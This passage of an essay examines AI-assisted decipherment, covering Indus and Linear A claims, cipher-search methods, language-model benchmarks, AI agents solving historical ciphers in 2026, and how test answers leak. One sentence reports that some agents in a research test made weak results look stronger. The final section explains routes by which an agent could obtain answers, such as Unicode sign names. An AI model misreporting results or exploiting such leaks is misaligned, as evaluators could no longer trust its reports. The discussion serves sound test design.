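Tamil won. Raj says the work gives readings for 150 signs, which make up 86% of the legible signs, and makes nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions readable.

As a control, Raj and the collaborators scrambled the signs on the seals and tested all three languages again, expecting to find nothing readable. This was sensible, but scrambling destroys the order of the signs as well as any message. SIGIL's seals also have openers and closers, so a method that looks for titles in one place and names in another would probably do better on SIGIL than on a scrambled copy of it. A scrambled control can therefore expose a method that finds a reading for any arrangement of signs, but not one that mistakes orderly emblems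 for language.

The comparison of languages has a similar weakness, because one of the three candidates had to come first even if all three were wrong. The information architect Harsha Garlapati ran Raj's code with Japanese, which nobody thinks the Indus people spoke, and found that the code could "read" the same seal. Garlapati suspects that the method rewards names that are easy to draw, and concludes that nobody has cracked the script.

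Garlapati's result shows that the method can produce a false reading, but not that Tamil is wrong, because one readable seal is weak evidence of how well Japanese fits the whole corpus. A stronger test would score a dozen unrelated languages on every seal, using name lists of equal length, and see whether Tamil still stood out. It would also matter whether a sign kept one meaning throughout. If a sign could depict any of three things, and each had four possible words, a five-sign seal would have 12⁵, or nearly 250,000, possible readings. Requiring each sign to stand for the same word on every seal would remove most of that freedom.

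### A Semitic reading of Linear A

Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed in June 2026 that Linear A records an extinct Semitic language, a forerunner of Hebrew. An acquaintance of his wrote the fullest account, AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), and reported that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. Di Mino had started in January and used the coding agent Claude Code to write programs that searched and cross-referenced the inscriptions. He proposes sounds for 40 signs, including 13 that nobody could read before, and English translations for 408 words.

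The main discovery concerns a prayer formula found at five sanctuaries on Crete. Most Linear A signs resemble Linear B signs and probably had similar sounds, so scholars could already read the first word as *a-ta-i-?-wa-ja*, with one unknown sign. Di Mino took that sign to be *na*. This gives the consonants *n-w-y*, a Semitic root meaning "to dwell".

The problem is that he chose the sign's sound and the word's meaning together. Hebrew has other verbs of the same shape, such as *q-w-y*, "to hope", *ts-w-y*, "to command", and *r-w-y*, "to drink one's fill". A different guess at the unknown sign would have produced one of these, and at least two of them would suit a prayer. The value *na* needs support from words outside the formula, where the investigator can't choose a meaning to fit the sound.

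Barber thinks Linear A has too little text in the Semitic case too, so the translations may remain impossible to prove or disprove. Di Mino's claim to have found the sounds of five Linear B signs that scholars could not read is easier to test. Linear B records Greek, so each of those sounds should complete recognisable Greek words or names wherever the sign occurs. If they do, that would be stronger evidence than many plausible translations of prayers.

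### What a grader needs

A grader needs both a reading that predicts new text and a method that fails on nonsense. Predicting new text is not enough alone, since the looser Sanskrit method "read" 93% of held-out texts that contained no language. A stricter method might find nothing in nonsense and still assign the wrong values to a real script's signs, which only new text would reveal.

The prediction also has to be about what the text says or how it sounds. A program that fills in missing signs has learned which signs go together, and SIGIL shows that it can do this even when the signs don't record a language. Blegen's tablet was a harder test because the words had to match the drawings.

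The recent claims suggest a set of checks that catch different faults:

| What to run the method on | Result that should worry a grader |
|---|---|
| The real signs in scrambled order | The texts are as readable as before |
| Invented emblems such as SIGIL | Any fluent reading |
| The real texts with an implausible language, such as Japanese | It fits as well as the proposed language |
| Known texts in the proposed language | The method can't read them |
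| Different parts of the corpus, starting afresh each time | The same sign gets different values |

The investigator should fix the sign values and the rules for using them before seeing the held-out text, because each later adjustment restores some of the freedom to make the reading fit, which the test is meant to measure. A grader also has to see the record of failed attempts. If a wrong language has a 5% chance of passing a check by luck, an agent that tries 20 wrong languages in an afternoon has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass.

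## What can algorithms and language models solve when the problem is set up for them?

A program can try twenty languages in an afternoon if someone has transcribed the signs and specified the type of cipher. It then only has to find the key, which computers have been good at for years.

### Searching for a key

In the standard method, a program proposes a key, deciphers the text with it, and scores the output by how closely it resembles the expected language. It then repeatedly makes a small change to the key, keeping the change if the score rises and undoing it if the score falls.

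The three notes about Anna are long enough to show this. Suppose a very crude model of English gives one point whenever two neighbouring letters in a word form one of ten common pairs: TH, HE, IN, ER, AN, RE, ON, AT, EN or ND. The search has reached the key that produces the first line below, and each attempt swaps two plaintext letters in the key.

| Letters exchanged | Output | Score | Decision |
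|---|---|---|---|
| (starting point) | OEET ANNA AT NSSN, ANNA IAR TIE OAH, DLUN TIE OAH | 3 | |
| I and H | OEET ANNA AT NSSN, ANNA HAR THE OAI, DLUN THE OAI | 7 | Keep |
| T and N | OEEN ATTA AN TSST, ATTA HAR NHE OAI, DLUT NHE OAI | 6 | Undo |
| O and S | SEET ANNA AT NOON, ANNA HAR THE SAI, DLUN THE SAI | 8 | Keep |
| S and R | REET ANNA AT NOON, ANNA HAS THE RAI, DLUN THE RAI | 9 | Keep |

The program is now close to the answer, but under this model of English the version with REET scores higher than the true message, which begins MEET ANNA and scores only 8. Practical programs avoid such mistakes by using the probabilities of longer strings, often six letters, or a neural network that predicts the next letter.

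A search can also get stuck on a key that no single exchange improves, even though a much better key exists. Some programs therefore start again from many random keys. Others use *beam search*, which builds many partial keys at once and keeps only the most promising. Keeping more of them can greatly reduce errors. *Decipherment as Regression* (Kambhatla, Born and Sarkar, 2023) lists the results of earlier programs on the Zodiac's first cipher, which has 408 symbols. One program that kept 100,000 partial keys ran for over an hour and got 95% of the symbols wrong. With a million, it ran for nearly ten hours and got 2.7% wrong. The program was set up for the correct cipher type and language both times, so a failed search is weak evidence that either is wrong.

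### Ugaritic, Copiale and Linear B

*Unsupervised Analysis for Decipherment Problems*, a 2006 paper by Kevin Knight and colleagues, applied this kind of reasoning to decipherment in general. It treated a ciphertext as ordinary text that had passed through a "noisy channel", which replaced its letters. With no solved examples to learn from, the program gave each possible replacement a probability and kept adjusting the probabilities to make the observed text more likely. People still supplied a clean text and a model of the language behind it.

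Benjamin Snyder, Regina Barzilay and Knight applied the idea to a lost script in 2010, in *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment*. They chose Ugaritic, which scholars had deciphered by hand 80 years earlier, and gave their program Hebrew as a related language. The program looked for letter matches that would make Ugaritic words, prefixes and suffixes resemble Hebrew ones. For example, the word for "king" has the consonants *m-l-k* in both languages. The program matched 29 of the 30 Ugaritic letters correctly, and found the right Hebrew relative for 60% of the words that had one. It succeeded at finding sound values, but the researchers had removed much of the difficulty by choosing Hebrew for it.

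The Copiale cipher required more judgement. It fills a 105-page German manuscript from the eighteenth century and uses about 100 different signs, some of them Roman letters and others abstract symbols. Knight, Beáta Megyesi and Christiane Schaefer, who solved it in 2011, first assumed that the Roman letters carried the message and that the symbols were there to mislead. They tried about 80 languages without success. In fact, the symbols spelled out German, and the plain Roman letters marked the spaces between words. The text describes the rituals of a secret society called the Oculists.

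Software helped the team group signs that behaved alike and identify the language. But the team had given the first search only the Roman letters, so it could not have revealed that those letters were spaces. People had to drop the assumption that the Roman letters carried the text before the software could help.

In 2019 Jiaming Luo, Yuan Cao and Barzilay published *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, which describes a program for deciphering lost languages. The program pairs words of the lost language with words of a known relative, choosing the set of pairs with the lowest total mismatch. It then uses those pairs to improve its estimate of how the signs correspond, and repeats both steps. It beat the best earlier result on Ugaritic by 5.5 percentage points and correctly translated 67.3% of the Linear B words that had Greek relatives. Braović and colleagues explain that researchers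 still run programs on solved scripts because the methods might help with unsolved ones.

That 67.3% is hard to compare with what Ventris did. The program started with an agreed sign list and a list of Greek words, and it did only the last of Ferrara and Tamburini's six steps. Ventris began without knowing which language the script recorded, and he had no reliable sign list until 1951.

### Solving without a search

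More recent systems learn to solve ciphers from examples instead of searching for each key separately. Kambhatla and colleagues generated two million *homophonic* ciphers, in which a common letter has several alternative symbols, and replaced each symbol with a number showing the order in which it first appeared. The first note about Anna would become 1223 4554 43 5665. This removes the shapes of the symbols but keeps the pattern of repeats, which is all that different ciphers have in common.

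A network trained on such number sequences deciphered the Zodiac's first cipher in about two seconds, with 1.9% of the symbols wrong. Most of the computing was done during training, which took about 50 hours. The same approach deciphered an early sixteenth-century letter, apparently addressed to Henry VIII, with 1.1% of the symbols wrong, despite spellings such as *pleis* for "please". It did worse on a cipher from 1624 that has 171 characters and 47 different symbols, getting 18% wrong. By Shannon's formula, about 70 letters should be enough to determine a key of that size, so the method needed either more text than the theoretical minimum or English closer to its training text.

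Shen and Smith (2025), in *ALICE*, trained a network to solve famous quotations enciphered by simple substitution, writing out the whole solution in one pass. After training on 1,000 different keys, it failed on new ones, but about 1,500 were enough for it to solve nearly all quotations enciphered with new keys. There are 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) possible keys, so the network must have learned a method.

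Shen and Smith also decoded the model's guesses at each of its twelve layers. The early layers mostly got the letter frequencies right, and words formed in later layers. In one example, layer eight produced "ICARINATION TO WIVE" and layer ten produced "IMAGINATION TO LIVE".

Shen and Smith report an error rate of 1.09% for ciphers under 128 characters, against 7.68% for the best earlier system. The real gap is probably smaller. The earlier systems were tested on excerpts from a Wikipedia article, which in this short group had only 16, 32 or 64 characters. Shen and Smith seem to have used their own quotations, many of which were longer. They also left spaces and punctuation unenciphered and counted them as correct characters.

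Three systems have been compared on the Borg cipher, a seventeenth-century book in enciphered Latin:

| System | Characters wrong | Page |
|---|---|---|
| Nada Aldarrab and Jonathan May (2021) | 5.47% | 0002r |
| Kambhatla and colleagues | 4.10% | 0011v |
| Shen and Smith | 2.80% | 0011v |

The first system worked on a different page, and the last figure is an average of 100 runs with error rates from 0% to 6.25%. Shen and Smith enciphered the known Latin text again with random keys instead of using the signs in the book, so their network's input contained no misread signs. None of the three systems was given the language in advance, but Latin was among the languages each had learned.

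When Kambhatla and colleagues gave the Borg page to a network trained only on English, it got 45% of the symbols wrong. After a person corrected three words, *aperitione*, *emorrhoidarum* and *cum*, the error fell to 3.9%. The network's method was already usable, but it needed corrections from someone who knew Latin. Those corrections acted as cribs, as THE GAS CHAMBER did for the Zodiac solvers.

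### Getting from the page to the signs

Most of these systems start from typed symbols, which take a long time to produce. Once the Copiale team had a sign list, it transcribed a page in about 35 minutes. At that pace, all 105 pages would take about 61 hours. The *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology* contains several attempts to shorten this stage.

George Lasry, who worked on Mary Stuart's letters, tried to speed up the transcription of the Borg manuscript. He spent three and a half hours marking 1,519 signs on five pages by hand, then trained a program to find and label the rest. Correcting its work on the next five pages took 45 minutes. After he retrained the program, correcting another five pages took 20 minutes. The first five pages contained only 50 of the 70 kinds of sign in the collection, so a sign list based on them would have been incomplete.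 Lasry calls the list "a research output, not an input", and notes that transcription errors often show up only when a decryption attempt fails.

Megyesi's group in Stockholm and its partners in Barcelona tried to skip transcription. Marino Oliveros-Blanco and colleagues trained one network to produce German directly from photographs of Copiale lines, and compared it with a pair of networks that first transcribed the signs and then deciphered them. The single network got 51.4% of the characters right and the pair got 39.6%. This comparison makes the single network look better than it should, because the first network in the pair transcribed the signs with a character error rate of 1.4%, and anyone could have applied the published key to that transcription and read nearly everything.

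Oliveros-Blanco and colleagues called 51% the ceiling for the 2,000 or so lines available. In the same volume, Lei Kang and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, far exceeded that with 1,269 training lines, after first training their network on 66,492 lines of ordinary handwriting. Its character error rate on new Copiale lines was 11%, compared with 39% for Oliveros-Blanco's network and 46% for Kang's network without the extra handwriting. Both systems learned from lines paired with the 2011 solution, so they can help read more of a solved cipher but cannot solve a new one.

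### Language models on fixed puzzles

General language models have a wider range than these specialised networks, but in most published tests they have been much less accurate. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, tested seven models on 501 texts encrypted or encoded in nine ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Without examples, it exactly recovered 98% of texts in which every letter had moved three places along the alphabet and 92% of those with the alphabet reversed, compared with 66% and 12% for GPT-4o. Both failed completely on Bacon's cipher, which replaces each letter with a fixed group of five As and Bs. A child can decode it with a table of the groups, but it is rare in training text and makes a message very long. The models were also limited to 1,536 tokens, or word fragments, per answer, which left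 little room for reasoning.

In some of the mistakes, models wrote plausible English instead of applying a key. GPT-4o mini turned "Patients with hypertension should monitor" into "patience with your expectations should monitor". It decoded the rest of the sentence almost perfectly, so the same three-letter shift would have given it the first words.

One task labelled hard was easier than it looked. It used RSA, a standard modern cipher, with a modulus of only 3,233. A number that small can hold just one character, so the same character always became the same number. At least the longer texts could therefore have been solved with a key search, like an ordinary substitution cipher. No model got more than 1% of the texts right.

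*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on 2,358 problems using nine ciphers, some of them custom-made. Models trained to reason at length differed markedly in performance from ordinary chat models, but even the reasoning models had serious trouble with classical ciphers.

*Reasoning Over the Glyphs* (Shih, Lin and Hsieh, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five puzzles from language competitions. Each puzzle gave sample words in an unfamiliar script and enough clues to work out the rules. All three models were nearly perfect on a puzzle in Malayalam, a major Indian language, when they saw the real letters. When the researchers replaced each letter with a numbered placeholder, GPT-4o and Gemini did much worse, although the logic of the puzzle hadn't changed. The models had been relying on what they knew of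 Malayalam. In Avoiuli, a script from Vanuatu, a sign and its mirror image are the same, but no model noticed this. An investigator who missed it would list too many signs.

Shen and Smith also report an anecdotal test in which they gave GPT-5 a 23-letter puzzle whose answer was SIMPLICITY SAVES STRENGTH. After more than a minute, it answered UNDERSTAND YOUR LIMITS. The text is shorter than the unicity distance of 28 letters, so a solver could reasonably miss the intended answer. But GPT-5 could have rejected its own answer by counting letters, because the puzzle's words had ten, five and eight letters, while those in its answer had ten, four and six.

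These are mostly models of 2024 and 2025. Antal, Pavuk and Zajac (2026), in *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, used a later one, GPT-5.2, on photographs of enciphered postcards from the early twentieth century. They report selected examples with no success rate, but the examples show how much help the model needed:

| Postcard | Help from the researchers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers standing for letters in alphabetical order | None beyond the request | Solved, with a few small mistakes |
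| Pigpen, a cipher of angular shapes and dots | The cipher type, the orientation of the card, a note that there were errors, and the key | Solved |
| Letters, numbers and symbols mixed | None that solved it | Five words |
| Writing stretched until it is illegible | Detailed instructions, then the model's own corrected image fed back to it | Read |

GPT-5.2 corrected most of its misreadings of the number cipher while deciphering it, presumably because the wrong letters produced misspelled words. This is a small example of the loop between transcription and decipherment that Lasry describes. GPT-4o failed to solve the card because it made too many errors copying the numbers.

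In one attempt at the Pigpen card, GPT-5.2 tried the wrong version of the cipher and found the right key on a website only after the researchers told it to look for another version. In a further attempt, they asked it to find the key by brute force, and it failed. Antal and colleagues conclude that GPT cannot solve a Pigpen cipher with an unfamiliar key. That conclusion is too strong, because a program like the one that deciphered the notes about Anna does not depend on which shapes stand for the letters. The model needed to recognise that this was an ordinary substitution problem, write such a program, and have enough correctly copied text to run it on.

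Newer models are much better at writing and running code, so these scores are weak evidence of what an agent can do today. The most recent result on comparable puzzles is GPT-6 Astra's 26.7% on *Visual Cipher Bench*, where the difficulty was finding the rule.

### What people had already settled

Once someone has separated the signs, identified the type of cipher and chosen a related language, the rest can be a short search. In each of these cases, people had done much of the investigation before the program started:

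| Problem | Settled beforehand | Remaining task |
|---|---|---|
| Ugaritic, 2010 | Sign list, word divisions, Hebrew as a relative | Match letters and words |
| Linear B, 2019 | Sign list, word lists, Greek | Match signs and words |
| Borg, 2025 | Perfect transcription, cipher type, a shortlist of seven languages | Find the table of replacements |
| Copiale images, 2026 | The German text of 1,269 lines | Read more lines in the same cipher |

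Key search programs are still useful because they let an investigator test a vague idea in minutes. Oranchak and Blake could not have gone through 655,088 reading orders without one, and an agent with such a program has a great advantage over Ventris or Champollion. But a high score on a problem prepared in this way measures knowledge of the language, accurate copying and the quality of the search. It gives no evidence that the agent would have chosen the right problem to search or noticed a wrong choice.

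The stages also depend on one another. A failed search may mean that the language is wrong, that two signs in the list are really one, or that the program kept too few partial keys. Deciding which of these to doubt is a large part of the work, and adding up separate scores for transcription, identification and key search would not measure it. Agents that attempted unsolved ciphers in 2026 had to make that decision themselves. If a tester turned Copiale into a benchmark by supplying a transcription with the Roman letters already marked as spaces, the agent could not make the mistake that stopped Knight's team.

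## What did AI agents do with unsolved ciphers in 2026?

In February 2026 Satoshi Tomokiyo, who helped decipher Mary Stuart's letters, noted on his website Cryptiana (2026) that AI had failed at a simple puzzle. It was a long number equal to 2⁵ × 3¹⁴ × 5⁹ × 7⁷ × 11¹³ × 13¹, whose exponents give the alphabet positions of the letters in ENIGMA. Tomokiyo also keeps a public list of unsolved historical ciphers. He told the news agency AFP in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026) that people using AI had solved most of them by mid-October, all within about a month.

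Four of the year's solutions come with enough detail to compare:

| Cipher | Model | Who picked the problem | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Urquhart's Cyphral Distich, 1653 | Claude Fable 5.1 | The agent, within limits | 44 minutes |
| Letter to Marshal Marmont, 1809 | GPT-6 Astra | The user | Six hours |
| German radio message, 1918 | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Not stated |
| Enigma message, 1941 | GPT-6 Astra | The agent, from one website | Two days |

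### A prayer hidden in a book

The Scottish royalist Sir Thomas Urquhart ended his book *Logopandecteision* with the Cyphral Distich, two lines of 32 numbers each. The journal *Notes and Queries* posed it as an open problem in 1899, and later attempts to find a table of replacements for the numbers failed.

*Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes how Vals AI asked the agent to solve any unsolved cipher, and encouraged it by telling it to look up the model's successes in mathematics. The agent was to avoid ciphers that already had solutions or could support many plausible answers, and the very hardest ones, such as the last passage of the Kryptos sculpture. It looked over several problems, dropped those on which it wasn't making progress, and settled on the Distich. It reached a solution after 44 minutes and 176,000 tokens, without intervention. Jaff doesn't say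 whether the 44 minutes include the time spent choosing a cipher.

The decisive clue was in the book itself, where 32 petitions come just before the cipher. Urquhart calls them Proquiritations and emphasizes their number. The poem that accompanies the cipher promises the reader "his own heart's wishes", and the petitions are phrased as wishes, so the agent used them as the key. For each number in a line, it went to the petition in the same position, counted that many words in, and took the first letter of the word it reached. The first number is 5, and the fifth word of the first petition begins with O. The second number is 3, and the third word of the second petition begins with G. The first line reads O GOD UPHOLD KING CHARLS THE SECOND AND, and the second is a plea for God to make him ruler of "this land".

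This solution is very unlikely to be a coincidence. At 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, 64 letters of English provide about 205 bits of evidence. Once the rule is chosen, the book determines every letter, so the agent could vary only the rule. Even if it had tried a million rules, that would offset only 20 bits of the evidence, which seven letters would cover. The one irregularity is that the Latin phrase *hinc inde* has to count as a single word.

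Urquhart had published a longer cipher of the same kind, the Cyphral Octastich, in *The Jewel* in 1652. It has 285 numbers, and the book has 284 numbered pages. The agent applied the same rule with pages in place of petitions and obtained a rhyming prayer for Charles II. This solution fits less exactly than the first. Of the 275 positions the agent counted as readable, 231 matched exactly and the other 44 were one to three words off, for reasons such as hyphenated words at the top of a page. A decipherer who could shift the count at will by up to three words in either direction would have seven choices for each letter, or 2.8 bits of freedom, which would cancel most of the redundancy of English.

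But the agent needed this freedom at only 44 positions, and further evidence for the reading doesn't depend on the English making sense. Urquhart nearly always used the first word on the page that began with the letter he wanted, so rarer initials tend to have higher numbers. In the Distich, for example, the T of THE is numbered 1 and the K of KING is numbered 70. A false reading would be unlikely to produce this pattern across hundreds of numbers.

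The agent also reported that it couldn't read nine letters in the fifth line, which come out as CONERTHTO. It tested several explanations, including shifted pages, a dropped letter and misprinted numbers, but none gave English. It noted that from position 159 onwards, every number refers to the page before the expected one. It found no free images of the 1652 book and said someone would need to check a printed copy.

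The agent saved a script that prints all 285 positions, a file describing the solution, and a status file on famous ciphers. The status file presumably records what the agent tried before it chose Urquhart. It would be more useful than the solution for judging how the agent worked, but Jaff's post only mentions it and doesn't reproduce its contents.

### Disputes over the printed source

The agent had taken the Distich from an 1834 edition, so Urquhart might not have written it. On 9 September a reader of security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2026), linked to a purported refutation. Another reader quoted an unsourced Wikipedia passage saying the British Library's copy of the 1653 book doesn't contain the cipher.

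A day later a commenter called kjfriedo reported on Schneier on Security that a 1653 copy in the National Library of Scotland does contain it, so the gap was peculiar to the London copy. Kjfriedo also obtained scans of a 1652 *Jewel* in Glasgow, in which the leaves with the Octastich are original to the volume. Applying the rule to those pages produced the same text the agent had reported, CONERTHTO followed by the beginning of the word THIS. The page numbers run without a break, so a missing or repeated page can't explain the shift at position 159. Kjfriedo had not yet checked all 285 positions.

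The nine letters remain unexplained. According to the agent, eight of them are the first occurrence of that letter on the page, which suggests that Urquhart meant to write them and that the printer didn't garble the numbers. An anonymous reader proposed that Conerth was a family name, but nothing else in the text supports this.

David Oranchak, one of the solvers of the Zodiac 340 cipher, worked through both solutions in a video and wrote in November that they appear to be correct. But he had traced the Distich back only to the 1834 edition and the Octastich only to one from 1983, and was still asking for earlier sources. The evidence that both ciphers were in the original books comes mainly from one pseudonymous commenter.

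### One blurry page from Napoleon's army

In 1809 Napoleon's stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, sent an enciphered letter to Marshal Auguste de Marmont, who was on the eastern shore of the Adriatic, far from any other French troops. Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of the letter. According to Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*, the model finished deciphering it six hours later. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the image was a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French army journal, so the model had to transcribe the symbols as well as find the key.

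The text has two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, and gives the positions of French and allied troops. Deciphering it is harder than most tests that supply typed symbols.

Church argues that the key can be tested mechanically and that a wrong one would have "essentially zero chance" of producing a coherent, historically consistent letter. That argument is good for signs that occur often. If the cipher also has special signs for names or whole words, as many keys of the time did, the readings of any that occur only once are less certain. Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period to get the solution. He spent some evenings going over it, then asked Tomokiyo to verify it.

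The letter's age is weak evidence of how hard it was to decipher, because it had been ignored in an online archive. Church told AFP that traditional methods work on such ciphers but take a lot of time, which historians prefer to spend on other problems. He thought AI mostly adds persistence.

### The right key under the wrong date

In *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher*, the pseudonymous blogger prinz (2026) presents a solution to a German army message from 27 November 1918. To encrypt a message in the army's ADFGVX cipher, a clerk used a square table to replace each letter with a pair of symbols taken from A, D, F, G, V and X, then rearranged the symbols with a keyword. Codebreakers have read hundreds of ADFGVX messages from 1918, but this was one of more than a dozen that had remained unsolved.

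The keyword is TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG ("movement of troops"), which has 19 letters. The message's 170 symbols fill eight rows under the keyword and leave 18 for a ninth, so every column has nine symbols except the last, under G, which has eight. The clerk sent the columns in the alphabetical order of the letters above them. The T column comes sixteenth, after fourteen columns of nine symbols and one of eight, so it begins with symbol 135 of the message, an A. The column under the first R comes thirteenth and begins with symbol 108, a V. In the square table, AV stands for E, the first letter of the German word *ein*.

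The 85-letter message reports that an English cruiser has arrived at Sevastopol and that an allied squadron follows on the 26th. The cruiser's arrival date is garbled as "S4". The agent then found the log of HMS *Canterbury*, which records the ship's arrival on 24 November and the squadron's on the 26th. The agent apparently didn't use the log to find the key, so the log was a good independent check on the decipherment.

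The keyword was already known from a published history of German military ciphers. But according to the book, the Germans introduced it on 9 December, twelve days after this message. The model suggested that this is why earlier codebreakers missed it. A computer could quickly test every known keyword against every unread message, so the only obstacle was the assumption that this keyword was not yet in use. The post by prinz includes no log showing whether the agent questioned that assumption or simply tried the whole list. The solution may not be new, since prinz says only that they know of no earlier one.

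### The Enigma message and its logs

Frode Weierud, a veteran codebreaker, publishes unbroken German Army messages on his website, Crypto Cellar Research. On 15 September, Carter Leffer asked him to check a solution to one of them, MVUEH, which was sent on 10 July 1941 and which people had been trying to break since 2005. Weierud (2026) writes in *The MVUEH Break* that he saw immediately that the solution was correct, and that GPT-6 Astra had produced it "entirely on its own". Leffer had only told it to see whether it could break any of the unbroken messages on the site.

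MVUEH was a good choice for the agent. Crypto Cellar Research's *Overview of still unbroken 1941 Messages* (2026) lists eight messages from July 1941 that were still unbroken in late July 2026, and MVUEH was the longest of them, with 82 letters. Three messages from September 1941 were longer, but MVUEH had other advantages. Leffer's case study *MVUEH* mentions a second copy of the ciphertext, a recorded header, and solved messages from the same period.

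The clue came from one of those messages, SIPVX, which was next in the log and which Alex Shovkoplyas had broken in 2017. The agent soon suspected that the two texts were related. After trying many other approaches, it used the repeated place name ROSENOWROSENOW as its crib. It then wrote an Enigma simulator and a software version of the bombe, the wartime machine that used cribs to search for settings, and found the key. The sender was in Rosenow and wanted to know his route of march. The decrypted text was almost identical to that of SIPVX.

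The crib covers 14 letters, which leaves 68 to test the result. The machine had about 159 quintillion possible daily settings, or 67 bits. By Shannon's formula, about 21 letters should be enough to identify the right one. The header provided a further check, because its three enciphered letters had to give the starting position that worked for the message. A wrong setting would pass about once in 17,576 attempts.

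Weierud gives several reasons why people had failed to break the message. Its settings were completely different from those of the other messages that day, the transcription contained errors, and the left-hand rotor turned partway through, which rarely happens.

The agent also seems to have had better evidence than most of its predecessors. The site labels the second copy as part of a find in the German federal archive, which Weierud announced in July 2026, so earlier codebreakers probably never saw that copy. The same find had already helped people. According to Crypto Cellar Research's *German Army Enigma Messages*, another 1941 message that had resisted all attempts was broken on 14 July, after related messages were discovered in the archive. The agent's two days of work should therefore be compared with the weeks or months that Weierud estimates a person would need, rather than with the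 21 years since 2005.

Weierud could not fully trace the agent's sources. An extract from its log gives the correct reference numbers for two volumes in the federal archive, but those numbers don't appear on the website. Weierud had spent several weeks researching those files himself. In a comment under Schneier's *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026), he wondered whether the agent had registered with the archive as a researcher. The extract suggests a simpler explanation, because it records that the agent inspected catalogue entries and that the archive's viewer had not shown it the scans. Only Leffer has all the logs, so Weierud's statement that the agent worked alone depends partly on Leffer's account.

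Weierud doubts that the archive volumes mattered to the break, which weakens part of the historian Breen's interpretation in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026). Breen thinks the key step was noticing the full range of available information, and cites the note about the archive find. The solved message next to MVUEH in the log is better evidence for Breen's view.

On 20 September someone used Claude Opus 5 to break a second message from the list, one dated 31 July 1941. The crib was XHARTJENSTEINX, a very common signature in this traffic. Begeek's *Enigma* (2026) reported a week later that only seven unbroken Enigma messages remained. The July list had more than seven from 1941 alone, so the figure may cover a smaller set.

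### Easy problems and missing failures

All four solutions are far better supported than the AI-assisted readings of the Indus script and Linear A, because each applies a fixed rule to enough text. But they are successes on problems that people or agents chose partly because they looked solvable. Breen writes that a historical problem suits current models when experts have already identified it, the data are online, it draws on the models' skills in languages and mathematics, writing code helps, and a solution can be clearly proved or disproved. Most historical questions don't meet all of these conditions.

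People rarely write up failed runs. Jaff mentions months of attempts with other leading models, none of which produced a verified solution, but doesn't say how many there were or what went wrong. Breen describes one negative result, from asking Astra to work out a book that the Elizabethan occultist John Dee believed was in the language of angels. Astra concluded that almost all of the text was nonsense syllables. Breen finds this plausible because the man who dictated the book to Dee was probably a fraud. There is no solution to check the conclusion against, so Astra may have been right or may have given up.

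AFP reports dozens of new solutions to historical ciphers, but nobody has published the number of runs behind them, so the success rate is unknown.

Tomokiyo's list is the best answer to this objection because he compiled it from unsolved ciphers in general, not from ciphers that AI had solved. If AI has helped solve most of the list, the successes can't all come from choosing a few easy targets. The list still doesn't give a success rate per run, since many people may have tried the same cipher. It also includes only problems that someone had found and described online, so it already meets two of Breen's conditions.

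Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is too little related data. If an agent failed on one of these, the result would be hard to interpret, because even a month of faultless work might not solve it. For example, one of the open Enigma messages has only 20 letters, slightly fewer than the 21 needed to determine a key without outside help.

### Persistence, wide search or sustained reasoning?

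Church credits persistence, while a commenter quotes Schneier as saying that AI is good at "lots of searching and testing". Both descriptions fit parts of the evidence. The 1918 message needed little more than a wide search, because the right key was already on a list. The agent searched among problems until it found the Distich, which had an overlooked clue. Once it had noticed the 32 petitions, it only had to count words. Jaff admits that the clue was extremely simple and thinks other leading models might have solved this cipher too.

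A short run is also a weak test of memory. Some current models can take in 176,000 tokens at once, so the agent may never have had to rely on notes about work it could no longer see. Persisting also takes less of a person's time when an agent does the work. Six hours on a neglected letter would take up much of a historian's working day, but Church could start the run and do something else.

The Octastich gives better evidence of careful reasoning. The agent carried a rule from one book to another, noticed where the page count went wrong, and kept reading after nine letters, CONERTHTO, that made no sense. It could have changed a few numbers to turn them into English, but it left them as they were and reported the gap. Some agents in Epoch AI's research test instead made weak results look stronger.

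The Enigma run comes closest to a sustained investigation. The agent had to choose a message, compare faulty copies, connect the message with a solved one, pick a crib and build the software to test it, and most of these steps depended on earlier ones. It also abandoned many approaches, but the published accounts describe these in much less detail than the one that worked. They don't show whether the agent returned to any abandoned approach, or how long it kept to a wrong idea after the evidence went against it.

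None of the published accounts describes an agent that built days of work on a false assumption and then had to find the mistake and redo the work, as Rejewski did with the Enigma's entry wiring. That may have happened during the two days spent on MVUEH. Someone might be able to find out by going through Leffer's complete logs and dating each idea, as Ventris dated his.

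## How would knowing the answer spoil the test, and what can prevent it?

Leading models can already identify the language of the Linear B tablets as Greek, so an agent given the tablets today would start from the conclusion Ventris reached in June 1952. Linear B would otherwise seem a good test of whether an agent can recover from a false assumption, because Ventris's notes show which of his assumptions was false and how long he kept it.

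Testers call it *contamination* when the test-taker has access to the answer or to material that gives it away. This can happen in four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Four leaks

The most familiar leak is through training data. Books and web pages give the sound of nearly every Linear B sign, and this can help a model even if it doesn't recite the values. It might only be more likely to guess *a* for sign 08, and its notes would then look like good judgement. Two of the models that Shih and colleagues tested got similar help from their prior knowledge of Malayalam.

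An agent can also look up the answer during the test, and cutting off the internet may not prevent it. In Unicode, the standard that assigns names to computer characters, sign 08 is named "LINEAR B SYLLABLE B008 A", which ends with the sign's sound. The programming language Python includes a copy of these names, so an agent given the tablets as Unicode text could print the sound of most signs without going online. An agent with web access may search places the tester didn't think of. For example, the agent that broke an Enigma message inspected the catalogue of a German archive.

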